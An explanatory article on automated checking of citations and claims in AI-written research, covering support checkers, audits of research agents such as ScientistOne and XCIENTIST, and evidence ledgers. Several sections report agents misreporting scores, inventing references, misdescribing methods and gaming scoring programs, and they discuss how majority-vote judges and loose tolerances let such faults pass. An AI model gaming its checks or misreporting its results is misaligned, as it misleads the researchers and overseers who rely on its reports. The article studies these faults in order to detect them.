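*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested language models on unsolved biomedical questions and checked whether the papers they cited existed and supported their claims. Nearly all the papers existed, but 15.9% of those that did were judged not to support the claims. The judge, another language model, read only titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may support the claims in their full text. *MagTrace* (2026) had a model report the magnetic order of materials and found fewer contradicted claims when the model could search the literature. The cited abstract contradicted the model's claim in 21 of 122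 citations (17%) when it answered from memory, and in 65 of 1,274 (5%) when it could run a single search.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The task goes back to SciFact, a 2020 dataset that pairs claims written by experts with abstracts that support them, contradict them or leave them open. Checking a whole manuscript takes more steps. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, describe a tool for peer reviewers. Suppose a manuscript states that Lee's method reaches 95% accuracy while Cruz's runs in 10 milliseconds, and cites both papers. RefVerifier would proceed like this:

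1. It finds the two citations and matches them with entries in the reference list.
2. A language model splits the sentence, so that the accuracy goes with Lee and the running time with Cruz. Otherwise Lee's paper could fail the check for not mentioning Cruz's method.
3. The tool searches for a free PDF of each paper and compares the title on the first page with the reference.
4. A language model reads the paper and picks out the passages that bear on the claim.
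5. The model compares these passages with the claim, gives a verdict and explains it.

If a sentence describes a result of 87.3% as "five points above Smith et al.", the checker has to subtract five points to get the implied result for Smith et al., 82.3%, before looking for that number in the cited paper.

For the last step, *SemanticCite* (2025) gives an example of partial support. A source reports that regular exercise cut the risk of cardiovascular disease by up to 50% in some studies, with varying results, and the citing sentence claims that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction. Other sentences citing the same passage would get different verdicts:

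| Citing sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| In some studies, exercise cut the risk by as much as half | Supported |
| Exercise guarantees a 50% lower risk | Partly supported |
| No study has found that exercise lowers the risk | Contradicted |
| Exercise halves the risk of cancer | The source is silent |

Studies define these categories differently. *SemanticCite* labels a claim "unsupported" whether the source contradicts it or doesn't address it, while Mocan and colleagues reserve "not supported" for contradictions. The difference matters to a writer because a claim the source doesn't address needs a better citation, while a claim the source contradicts is usually wrong.

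A verdict also doesn't show whether a claim is true. Annotators for *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, had to mark a true claim as unsupported if the cited excerpts didn't back it. They also had to accept a claim that the excerpts did back, even if they suspected the source was wrong.

### CiteVerify: separate checks for separate faults

If a checker reports only that 5% of an agent's citations are bad, the developer can't tell whether to fix the reference list or the writing. CiteVerify, a tool from the organisation FirstPrinciples, checks for the two problems separately. Its developers, Sadeghi and Khajavi, explain in *Lab Notes* that it first tests whether a source exists, distinguishing invented works from real ones with wrong details, such as a truncated link. If the reference passes, the tool checks whether the source supports the sentence. If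 it doesn't, another step can search for a better source.

Sadeghi and Khajavi used CiteVerify to compare two versions of their organisation's literature-search agent on 46 physics reports. A language model wrote the reference list in the first version, and an ordinary program compiled it in the second.

| | List written by a model | List compiled by a program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Citations | 725 | 907 |
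| Invented works | 2 | 0 |
| Real works with wrong details | 10 | 2 |
| Claim–source pairs checked for support | 3,293 | 4,611 |
| Pairs in which the source contradicts the claim | 65 (2.0%) | 86 (1.9%) |

The new list removed most of the bibliographic errors but left the share of contradicted claims almost unchanged. This makes sense, because a correctly formatted reference doesn't help a model describe the paper accurately. A single count of faults would have risen from 77 to 88 and made the new version look worse.

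A cited paper can also fail to support a sentence without contradicting it. Sadeghi and Khajavi describe papers that are on the right topic but lack the specific number, support a narrower statement, or serve as background for a prediction they don't make. The tool itself produced all these verdicts, in one run of each version.

### When the abstract seems to be enough

CiteVerify reads the abstract first and fetches the full text only if the abstract doesn't show whether the source supports the sentence. This saves time, but the full text can cast doubt on an answer that seemed clear from the abstract.

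Suppose, for example, that a research agent cites the RefVerifier paper for the sentence "RefVerifier judges 71% of citations correctly." The abstract reports a verdict accuracy of 71% in a test with eight manuscripts, so a checker that read only the abstract would probably accept the sentence. According to the full text, one person labelled the 145 claim–source pairs in the test, and most of the claims were well supported. That person apparently marked 118 pairs as supported, in which case a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 81%. The 71% is therefore weak evidence that the tool can recognise a bad citation, and "partly supported" would be a fairer verdict on the agent's sentence.

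*DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested the abstract-first method on 91 citation sentences. The system settled 61 from the abstract, 57 of them correctly. It looked for the full text of the other 30, then reached the right verdict on 13 and a wrong one on seven. It left the remaining ten undecided, which was correct for nine of them.

However, the 57 correct verdicts don't show that stopping at the abstract is safe, because the dataset's labels are also based on abstracts. If the full text qualified one of those claims, the test would still count the early verdict as correct. *MedCite* (2025), which studies citations in medical answers, has the same limitation, since its guidelines told annotators to read only the abstract. (ScientistOne also uses abstracts when it checks citations during writing.)

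RefVerifier found evidence less reliably in full papers than in abstracts. The three passages it picked included the annotated evidence for 98% of claims when it searched abstracts and 68% when it searched full papers.

### Papers behind a paywall

A checker also needs access to the paper. Mocan and colleagues used a tool to search for 992 references and got the full text of 571 (58%). The rate was 86% in both computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 missing papers, 231 had no free copy anywhere, 113 had a free copy that the tool failed to find, and 77 lacked an identifier. About 7% of the PDFs the tool downloaded were not the cited work.

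About two-thirds of the biomedical citations remain unchecked because the tool could not open their sources. A checker may wrongly count such citations as faulty. Reviewers who tried RefVerifier found that it sometimes retrieved only the free first pages of a paywalled paper and returned "Not Supported", when it should have warned that the source was inaccessible. This is the same mistake as concluding that a paper is invented because a database doesn't list it.

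*InsightRAG* (2026), which presents a system for writing literature surveys, deliberately marks as unsupported any reference it cannot verify, without passing it to its judge. It also counts partial support as support. The first rule lowers the reported support rate and the second raises it, so the rate is hard to compare with those from other evaluations.

### How well models agree with experts

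RefVerifier's verdicts matched its annotator's on 71% of the 145 pairs. In most of the mismatches, the tool chose "partly supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported". Reviewers who tried the tool complained of the same problem, which small differences in terminology often caused.

On 100 biomedical citations from an earlier dataset, the model behind RefVerifier matched the labels 72–73% of the time when it received the relevant passages, but only 59–64% when the tool had to find them first. For these figures, Mocan and colleagues counted "partly supported" as "supported". When they counted it as "not enough information" instead, agreement fell from 72% to 32%. Much of a support checker's measured accuracy can therefore depend on how evaluators count "partly supported" citations.

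Models also differ in how they handle an abstract that leaves a claim open. Sadeghi and colleagues gave four models 565 citation sentences with abstracts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 34% of the claims left open as supported. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake, answering "not enough information" for 33% of the supported claims. The older GPT-4 was the most balanced. All four were good at spotting contradictions, but GPT-3.5 had written the contradictions by negating real sentences, so they may be easier to spot than natural ones.

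*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from answers to 800 medical questions. About 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support. In its 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, the automated judge agreed with a consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. If the other 12% were all errors by the judge in one direction, the true share of unsupported statements could be as low as 18% or as high as 42%.

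*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) compared a model's average support score for each AI-written research report with the human experts' average. The two differed by 0.29 on average, on a scale two points wide. This difference may understate the errors on single claims, because verdicts that are too strict can cancel out ones that are too lenient.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models detect wrong legal citations by replacing either the cited case or only the page number in real ones. The 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the wrong cases when the replacement came from an unrelated document. In court opinions, they caught 74–93% when the replacement was another case cited in the same opinion, but only 37–61% when just the page was wrong. They tended to accept a page because it was about the right topic, even when it didn't support the statement.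 Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the page errors. Telling the models to check the cited page raised their detection rates but produced more false alarms. A research agent could similarly cite a paper on the right method that never measured the quantity in question.

Experts also make mistakes when checking claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Four in five of these were false or unsupported, so rejecting every one would have scored about 80%, if any kind of rejection counted as correct. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which the specialists reviewed evidence from increasingly capable models.

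Their task was harder than checking whether a cited source supports a sentence, because they had to compare each claim with the wider literature. But the result suggests that when models and experts disagree, the experts are sometimes wrong. Labels that experts revise with a model's help may be better, but they are less independent of the models they will later be used to grade.

### XCIENTIST: sources, code and experiments

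Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, applied a support check to everything a research agent's claims are based on. They built XCIENTIST, an agent that stores the source passages, design changes and test results behind its work. They audited whether the cited literature supports an idea, whether the code that ran implements the method described, and whether the experiments justify the conclusion.

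An audit covered XCIENTIST and three other agents in three fields: memory systems for language models, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve heat equations. A language model extracted each agent's main claims, looked for evidence and judged it, while ordinary programs verified the quotations and recalculated numbers. In one confirmed mismatch, the second AI Scientist claimed that a training technique slightly helped on one heat problem and hurt on two others. According to the logged errors, the technique hurt on the first problem and helped on the other two.

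Across the nine combinations of field and question, XCIENTIST's "claim drift rate" was between 3.6% and 16.7%. The other agents' rates ranged from 10% to 100%, and each was higher than XCIENTIST's in every combination. But the rate adds confirmed mismatches to claims that the auditor could not verify. Separating the two, and adding up all nine combinations, gives a different picture. (A claim can appear more than once in these totals if it needed several kinds of evidence.)

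| Agent | Records | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches after a second review | Still unverifiable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 | 9 |
| Second AI Scientist | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 | 7 |

In the first audit, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches (0.8% and 0.9%). Their combined rates were 8% and 51%, and nearly all of the difference came from missing evidence.

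Suppose two agents make the same 100 claims, five of them false. The first keeps all its logs, so an auditor finds the five false claims and reports a rate of 5%. The second loses the logs for a random half of its claims. The auditor finds two or three false claims among the rest and can't judge the 50 without logs. Counting both, the auditor reports a rate of more than 50%, although the two agents' claims are equally true.

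Good records can make errors possible to find, but they don't prevent them either. XCIENTIST claimed that one part of its heat-equation model was essential because performance collapsed when the agent disabled it. According to the logs, the agent had skipped the part's training but left its untrained output in the final prediction, so it never tested the model without that part.

In the second review, Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the 198 unverifiable records. It found support for 135 of them, which confirms that most had been poorly documented rather than wrong. It also found 35 new mismatches, only one of them XCIENTIST's. After this review, the share of confirmed mismatches was 1% for XCIENTIST and 8% to 19% for the others. XCIENTIST's claims do seem to have matched their evidence more often, but the second review supports this conclusion much better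 than the original rates do.

The comparison still has weaknesses. XCIENTIST's developers ran it and judged each agent on its own claims, so an agent that claims less has an easier test. Human reviewers rechecked only 20 selected records. They kept 14 of the labels and changed the other six to "supported", five of them because they recovered missing records.

### Second-hand sources

One of those 20 records contains a citation that is traceable but lacks support. XCIENTIST attributed two findings to earlier work on MACLA, an agent memory system. The wording came from a summary in XCIENTIST's database, but the record contained neither the paper nor its abstract. The reviewers could trace the sentence to the summary but could not check whether the MACLA paper reported those findings, so they left the claim as unverifiable.

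Similarly, if an agent cites a review for someone else's experiment, the review may fully support the agent's sentence but exaggerate the original result. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) measured this "telephone effect" using 13 million pairs of citation sentences. When a paper describes an earlier finding inaccurately, later papers that cite both tend to describe the original even less accurately.

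Mocan and colleagues mention an older medical example, in which an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage spread through a network of 242 papers. Many citations in such a chain could pass a support check, because each source does contain the claim. A checker could reduce this risk by also checking any work that the supporting passage cites. This means finding another paper, which may be behind a paywall.

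### Several papers behind one claim

Suppose a sentence states that a method works on images and speech, and cites one paper about each. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* scores a claim against each of its sources separately, giving 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The sentence would score 0 against both papers, although together they fully support it. Splitting the sentence first, as RefVerifier does, would solve this.

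Splitting doesn't work when a claim combines results from several papers. One paper may show that method A beats B, and another that B beats C. Neither compares A with C, so the conclusion that A beats C is safe only if the tests were similar enough. The judge needs to see both papers together to decide this. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, takes this approach by asking experts for an overall verdict on all the relevant abstracts. Research reports may also give no citation for conclusions drawn from several papers, and Huang and colleagues point out that checking only cited sources misses these conclusions.

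It can also be unclear what a group of citations is supposed to support. EvoScientist cited several traffic-forecasting studies as the motivation for its design. The automated audit flagged this as a mismatch because one feature appeared in the agent's notes only as future work. Human reviewers accepted the sentence because they read it as describing what the studies suggested together and didn't expect each paper to support every feature.

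Claims that nobody has done something are harder still to check. The second AI Scientist stated that earlier methods had never separately tested a particular mathematical component. The archive held abstracts of four related papers, but these did not show which tests the researchers had run. The full texts could at most show that none of the four papers reports such a test.

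## ScientistOne: all the checks in one system

A support check can show that a source backs a sentence, but it won't detect that an agent took its own result from the wrong experiment. ScientistOne, a research agent from Google Cloud, checks references, numbers and methods while it writes. Its developers also built a separate audit for finished papers and used it to compare ScientistOne with four other agents. *ScientistOne* describes the agent, the audit and a standard for the evidence each claim needs.

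### Evidence for each kind of claim

The standard, called Chain-of-Evidence, requires a recorded path from every claim to a source. It covers four kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The method reaches 87.3% accuracy | A log or other recorded output with that result |
| Citation | Smith et al. report 82.3% | A database record of the paper, and contents that agree with the description |
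| Method | The network has three layers | The code that builds the network |
| Conclusion | The method beats Smith et al. by five points | The claims above, and valid reasoning from them |

In July, two of the developers published a shorter account, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), which gives the system a new name and calls it an experimental prototype. It divides the standard into two requirements. Completeness means every claim has a recorded chain of evidence, and correctness means the evidence supports the claim. Completeness is much easier for a program to check. If an agent links the 87.3% to line 412 of its log, the claim has a recorded source even if line 412 describes a different experiment.

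### Tagging claims before writing the paper

ScientistOne starts with two to four papers on its topic and follows their references and citations through Semantic Scholar to collect 2,000 to 5,000 candidate papers. A language model scores these for relevance and keeps about 500. Other agents read up to 100 of them in full and write a research brief with suggested baselines, an experiment plan and 25 to 40 references. Every reference in the finished paper comes from a database record, so the model never has to supply one from memory.

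The system then searches for a solution along several branches, and a fixed program scores each attempt. Meng and Pfister add that the raw scores go into a read-only record. A selector is supposed to drop solutions that break the task's rules. It then picks the best remaining one, and the system runs ablations on it.

Before writing any LaTeX, a model drafts the paper's argument in plain text and attaches a tag to each factual claim. In simplified form, part of the draft might look like this:

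```
Our method reaches 87.3% accuracy {experiment log, line 412},
five points above Smith et al. {research brief: 82.3}.
Most of the gain comes from the new sampling step {ablation 3}.
```

The draft goes through a loop with three steps:

1. **Ground.** An ordinary program checks the tags. The main score must match the best run, each baseline must appear in the research brief or carry the label "estimated", and every file or entry in a tag must exist.
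2. **Critique.** A model looks for problems that fixed rules can't find, such as contradictions, exaggerations and unfair comparisons.
3. **Resolve.** A model rewrites the draft to deal with both sets of complaints, and drops or weakens claims that lack support.

In the example, the ground step can establish that ablation 3 exists, but the critic has to judge whether the ablation shows that the sampling step produced most of the gain. The loop runs at most twice and stops early if the program finds no more problems or the number it finds stops falling. If too few claims have support, ScientistOne abandons the paper.

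The model then writes the LaTeX one section at a time. Rewording can introduce new errors, so a final Claim Verifier checks the text again. It compares each number with the tagged log line and the three lines on either side. For a citation, a model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence. For a description of a method, the verifier checks whether the sentence shares enough wording with the experiment log.

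A model rewrites or removes the sentences that fail. According to Meng and Pfister, though, the system restates overreaching claims more cautiously instead of removing them. ScientistOne releases the paper only if no serious violation remains.

The last two verifier rules are weaker than the standard. The citation rule doesn't use the full paper, even though ScientistOne may have read it earlier. The standard requires evidence for a method to come from the code, but an experiment log may describe something the code doesn't do.

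### An audit for any agent's papers

Other agents don't produce these tags, so the developers' audit works from the finished paper, its code and its bibliography. It has four checks:

- **Scores.** A model extracts the paper's main result, and the auditors run the submitted program again to see whether it gives the same number.
- **Rule violations.** A model reads the code five times, looking for tricks such as hard-coded answers, and at least three of the five readings must agree.
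- **References.** A program looks up every bibliography entry in four databases, and a model examines near matches.
- **Methods.** A model compares the method section with the code several times, and the majority verdict counts. It accepts simplified descriptions and objects only if the code uses a fundamentally different algorithm.

Some of the programs give slightly different scores each time, so the auditors run the scoring five times. With *s̄* as the mean score and *σ* as the standard deviation, the allowed difference is

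max(1%, 3*σ* / |*s̄*|).

If the runs average 80 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the tolerance is about 1.9%, and a paper could report anything from 78.5 to 81.5.

The audit is narrower than the standard because it doesn't test whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them or whether conclusions follow from the results. The developers list the first of these checks as future work.

### Results for 75 papers

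The developers gave five agents the same five tasks from ADRS, a benchmark of problems in computer systems. One task, Prism, is to distribute language models across GPUs, and another, Cloudcast, is to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers. Every agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers per task.

| Agent | Scores that matched | Papers with a rule violation | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
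|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Second AI Scientist | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

(The score check leaves out the three papers on one task because its scores depend on the speed of the hardware.)

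A good result on one check is weak evidence of good results on the others. The second AI Scientist invented no references, but fewer than half of its scores matched. DeepScientist's scores matched in 11 of 12 papers, but it invented a fifth of its references.

ScientistOne is the only agent in the table that did well on all four checks. On each individual check, at least one other agent came close to it or equalled it. Its lead over AI-Researcher on methods is only two papers, a gap that would arise by chance more than half the time if the two were equally reliable.

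DeepScientist's references show that an agent told to search may not do so unless the system forces it to. DeepScientist was instructed to find citations through scholarly databases and had the tools to do so, but it never used them in any of the 15 writing logs. One of the resulting entries credits a paper on coding agents to "Smith, J. and Doe, A."

AutoResearchClaw's three invented references are the same mistake repeated in three papers. Each cites a real 2013 paper by Sutskever and colleagues under the wrong title, which came from a hand-written list supplied with the software. A person probably made this error, and some of the citation checkers described earlier would classify it separately from citing a nonexistent work.

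The same agent had the most trouble describing methods, because the part that writes the paper has no information about how the program works. One paper reported a score of 3,311, only 3% above the rerun average of 3,214. But it described a fast cost estimate that would replace most runs of a slow simulator, while the code ran the full simulator every time.

A paper can also misinterpret a number that the code really produced. DeepScientist's only score failure was a Cloudcast paper that presented a cost as a benefit, so the worst result looked like the best. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it used an internal count instead of the benchmark's score.

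### How 22.79 became 25.39

In one Prism paper by the second AI Scientist, the selected program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39. Higher is better on this task, and the human benchmark is 21.89. The mistake made a 4% improvement over the benchmark look like 16%.

The auditors traced the score of 25.39 to an ablation called "Ablate KVPR-Aware Initialization". The second AI Scientist had chosen its program from the first two stages of its search. But the model that wrote the paper received summaries from all four stages, including the ablations, and attached an ablation's score to a different program.

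A simple number tracer would have passed the claim, because 25.39 appears in the agent's files. The score check caught the error because it ran the program submitted with the paper. ScientistOne's ground step should also prevent this error, since it compares the paper's main score with the best run.

Four of the second AI Scientist's seven score failures had this cause. The developers call it cherry-picking, but one of the four papers reported a score 4.7% too low, so the model did not always report the most favorable score. It may have mixed up which score belonged to which program.

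In two of the other failures, the program tuned itself during the original search but skipped the tuning when the auditors ran it. One of these programs scored 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without it. The auditors' test code switched off the tuning, so these two papers may have reported scores that their programs did achieve.

### Agents on unfamiliar tasks

None of the other four agents was designed for ADRS. The second AI Scientist was built for machine-learning experiments, and most of its first runs trained neural networks instead of solving the task. The developers rewrote its goals and 14 parts of its prompts before it produced valid solutions.

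Some of its failures probably come from this adaptation. The developers' test code imported the scoring program. In ten runs, the agent copied the import and broke the rules by using the scoring program to tune its solution. The extra code in its files also counted against it on methods. The developers recommend excluding this agent from comparisons of rule violations and methods.

They also changed how it selects its best program. Originally, a model chose the program, partly from plots. The new rule picked the program with the highest score, which was a different program in all 15 runs. The developers didn't have the papers rewritten, and their account doesn't make clear which program each check examined. The 22.79 case is probably unaffected, because a rule that picks the highest score across all stages should have found the ablation's 25.39.

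Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs failed in the rerun because they needed helper files that the auditors had not copied. ReAgent would have labelled such cases "Blocked", but this audit counts them as scores that didn't match. The missing files could therefore account for up to five of AutoResearchClaw's seven failures.

The developers say they gave the other agents generous limits and never repeated a run to improve a score. They also acknowledge that each agent's own creators might have got better results from it.

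### One trick, three agents and five votes

The table lists no rule violations for ScientistOne, but its developers report in a footnote that one of its programs contains one. The task, LLM-SQL, is to rearrange a table so that consecutive prompts to a language model start with the same text, which lets the model reuse earlier computation. Three agents put the columns in a different order for different groups of rows, then restored the original column names. In a table of cities and countries, "Paris" might end up in the country column. The scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check whether values were still in the right column.

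At least three of the judges' five readings flagged AI-Researcher's program, two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, so only AI-Researcher's counts as a violation in the table. ScientistOne still had at least one violation in 15 papers, which its own selector had failed to remove.

A majority vote reduces false alarms, but it also makes subtle faults easier to miss. If each reading independently had a 40% chance of detecting this trick, a majority of five would detect it only 32% of the time. With a 20% chance per reading, the majority would detect it 6% of the time.

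Repeated votes by the same model also can't correct a standard that is too strict or too lenient. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared two models as judges of research integrity on 30 submissions from another benchmark. Both were very consistent when they judged the same submission again, but GPT-6 Astra passed six of the 30 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Differences in the software around the models may partly explain the gap. A second model could therefore change the totals for rule violations and methods in the ScientistOne audit, though it wouldn't necessarily change the ranking.

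Longer searches make this check more important. When ScientistOne's developers doubled the number of solutions it could test per attempt, the share of LLM-SQL attempts flagged for gaming the score rose from about 0% to 50%. With five times the original number, the share reached about 70%. These figures come from one run of each setting, but they fit the general pattern that searches guided by a score produce solutions that game it.

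### What the Claim Verifier let through

One ScientistOne paper on Cloudcast described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with "LLM-guided evolutionary search". The submitted code was an ordinary routing program that never called a language model. The Claim Verifier passed the description, but the later audit caught the mismatch.

ScientistOne does use a language model to search for its solutions, so the writer may have confused how the system found the program with how the program works. A DeepScientist paper similarly described a search over 27 generations when the code was a fixed procedure for balancing loads. Such a search might well appear in an experiment log, and a check for shared wording would then accept the false description. According to the main text of *ScientistOne*, the verifier compares methods to code, but the detailed description mentions only the log.

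(Meng and Pfister use "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of what the other agents wrote. The original paper attributes the phrase to an AI-Researcher paper, but also to ScientistOne's own failure.)

The check on numbers is less reliable than its match rate (627 of 639) suggests. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the verifier, such as treating the "80GB" in a GPU's name as an experimental result. The developers found at most four real errors among the 12.

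They don't report a similar check of the 627 matches, which is where a wrong number is more likely to go unnoticed. With its 5% tolerance, the verifier could match a reported 87.3 to any logged value *L* for which

|87.3 − *L*| / *L* ≤ 0.05, or 83.1 ≤ *L* ≤ 91.9.

The verifier also accepts a match from nearby lines. Suppose the log lists five versions of a method, one per line, with accuracies of 84.2, 85.9, 87.3, 88.8 and 90.4. A sentence that reports 87.3 would match all five, so the check would not show whether the sentence names the right version. A loose tolerance therefore lets misplaced numbers pass, and these were the main fault that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. A tolerance based on the number of decimal places in the paper would be much stricter.

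### A system built to pass its own audit

ScientistOne's developers designed the system, the standard and the audit, and the three have a lot in common. ScientistOne gets its references from Semantic Scholar, one of the databases the audit searches for them. ScientistOne's ground step compares the main score with the best run, much as the audit does. The high marks are good evidence that these parts work as intended, but weaker evidence that the papers are free of other faults.

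Human reviewers checked every failure the audit reported in scores, rules and references, and removed a few false alarms. They checked only a sample of the verdicts on methods. They did not search systematically for faults the audit had missed, and the developers expect every agent's true failure rates to be higher than reported.

The audit also depends on tasks with a fixed scoring program. The developers ran ScientistOne on six other tasks, including brain-scan classification and training a small language model, but report no audit of the resulting papers. In biology or theoretical work, an auditor would often have no score to recompute.

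### Review scores

The developers had ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer that several of them had helped to build, rate all 75 papers on a ten-point scale:

| Agent | Average rating | Accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| ScientistOne | 4.5 | 6 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3.4 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 2.5 | 1 of 15 |
| Second AI Scientist | 2.5 | 0 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 1.9 | 0 of 15 |

They attribute ScientistOne's lead to the steps after the search for a solution, particularly the Claim Verifier, which removes claims that contradict a paper's own data. One rejected paper claimed a delay of less than a millisecond when its table gave 7.9 milliseconds. The explanation is plausible, since a reviewer could easily notice this contradiction.

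But the comparison can't isolate the verifier's effect, because the developers didn't test ScientistOne without it. ScientistOne also studies the literature more thoroughly and runs ablations. The second AI Scientist's papers had no figures, because the adapted software looked for the plot data in the wrong folder.

On the Cloudcast task, where lower costs are better, the human solution cost 626, and the best solutions by the second AI Scientist, AutoResearchClaw and AI-Researcher cost 627, 690 and 734. These results contradict the developers' claim that every agent matched or beat the human benchmark on all five tasks. ScientistOne beat it on every task, and its Cloudcast solution cost 618.

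Ratings also varied widely between ScientistOne papers that had all gone through the same verifier. The system's three papers on one task scored 1, 3 and 8. The developers blame exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which the verifier doesn't reliably catch.

Later reviews were less favourable. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer agent from the same Google group, rated the 21 papers that ScientistOne's developers had released, and ScholarPeer accepted three of them. The *ScientistOne* project website describes the 21 as papers from three benchmarks, so they are probably the original 15 and one for each of the six other tasks. If so, at least three of the six papers accepted originally were rejected this time.

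Another automated reviewer, from Stanford, accepted none of the 21 papers and gave them an average score of 4.1. It gave the same average to three papers released by DeepScientist's creators. This gives little reason to think that verified papers automatically get better reviews, though three is a very small sample and these weren't the DeepScientist papers from the audit.

### Adding one repair at a time

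In a more informative test of verification, Nam and colleagues applied the four-part audit to their own agent, ScientistTwo, and added repair steps one by one. The tasks came from papers accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

| Repairs in use | Scores that matched | Rule violations | Invented references | Methods that matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 19 of 1,840 | 39 of 50 |
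| Rules | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 19 of 1,817 | 38 of 49 |
| Rules and references | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 1,814 | 38 of 49 |
| Rules, references and methods | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 1,814 | 49 of 49 |

The rest of the system stayed the same, so the changes are much easier to attribute than the differences between the five agents. The rule check discarded one solution that gamed its score, so the total drops to 49. Removing all 19 invented references had no effect on the 11 misdescribed methods, which disappeared only when a coding agent compared each paper with its code and a writing agent corrected the method section.

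The last row probably overstates accuracy, because the repair steps look for the same faults as the audit. In both cases a language model compares the paper with the code, so both may miss the same mismatch. The method repair also changes only the description, not the experiment.

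## Keeping claims current when the evidence changes

The audits described so far compare a paper with its files at one moment. Suppose an audit confirms the 87.3%, and a month later someone finds that the evaluation script counted some test images twice. The corrected run gives 84.1%. The agent updates the results table but leaves unchanged the abstract's claim of a five-point lead over Smith et al. That claim passed the audit, but it is now wrong because the corrected lead is 1.8 points.

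Bug fixes in real software can change results substantially. In *AutoResearch*, Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of the affected code before and after each of 13 past revisions to scientific software. A revision of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, changed the probability of one class from 0.700 to 0.206, enough to reverse a yes-or-no prediction. A revision of squidpy, a package for analysing tissue data, lowered a p-value from 0.0444 to 0.0209. The researchers had earlier written that this p-value crossed the usual 0.05 threshold, but corrected this because both values are below it.

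### Records and the links between them

Kumar's team built a ledger for their research agent, AutoResearch, that stores a project as separate records of several types:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Run | One execution of the evaluation script |
| Evidence | The accuracy in that run's log |
| Claim | The method is more accurate than Smith et al.'s |
| Decision | Use this method in the remaining experiments |
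| Assertion | The sentence in the abstract that states the claim |

ScientistOne also attaches evidence to claims, but mainly to check a draft while writing it. The ledger keeps the links so that it can later trace what a change affects.

The ledger must record how the evidence supports each claim, because some results prove a claim only in combination, while others are alternatives. For each claim *c*, it stores a collection of sufficient sets, 𝒮(*c*), each of which is enough to justify the claim by itself. It also keeps two lists of what the claim needs whichever set it relies on. *R*(*c*) contains required evidence, such as the dataset behind every result, and *D*(*c*) contains other dependencies, such as a library version or a preprocessing script.

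A piece of evidence is live until someone rejects or replaces it, or until something it was derived from is lost. A claim is live if every member of at least one sufficient set is live, and so is everything on the two lists:

live(*c*) ⇔ [∃ *S* ∈ 𝒮(*c*) ∀ *e* ∈ *S*: live(*e*)] ∧ [∀ *e* ∈ *R*(*c*) ∪ *D*(*c*): live(*e*)].

Suppose E1 is the new method's accuracy and E2 is the accuracy of Smith et al.'s method on the same test set. Neither shows which method is better without the other. E3 is a direct comparison by another laboratory, which would be enough alone. Then 𝒮(*c*) = {{E1, E2}, {E3}}, and if the two lists are empty, the claim is live when (E1 and E2) or E3 is live:

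| Evidence lost | {E1, E2} | {E3} | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Broken | Intact | Live |
| E3 | Intact | Broken | Live |
| E1 and E2 | Broken | Intact | Live |
| E1 and E3 | Broken | Broken | No longer live |

The idea dates back to at least 1979, when Doyle described truth-maintenance systems, programs that revise a belief when its justification changes. *TRACE* (2026), which deals with outdated memories in groups of agents, refers to these systems. Kumar and colleagues implemented two classic versions and compared them with their ledger on 900 artificial changes. All three gave the same answers when the links were complete. The ledger mostly adds a safe way to save the changes and a history of them.

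### From a bug fix to a blocked sentence

When the corrected run replaces the 87.3%, the ledger does the following:

1. It marks the old result as superseded, along with any evidence derived from it.
2. It recomputes which claims are still live. An agent can't simply declare a claim supported, because the ledger derives that status from the links.
3. It flags the decisions and sentences that depended on a lost claim, and keeps those sentences out of the exported manuscript.
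4. It checks all the records for inconsistencies, such as a link to a deleted record. If there are none, it saves every change together (a commit). Otherwise, it returns to the previous version (a rollback).

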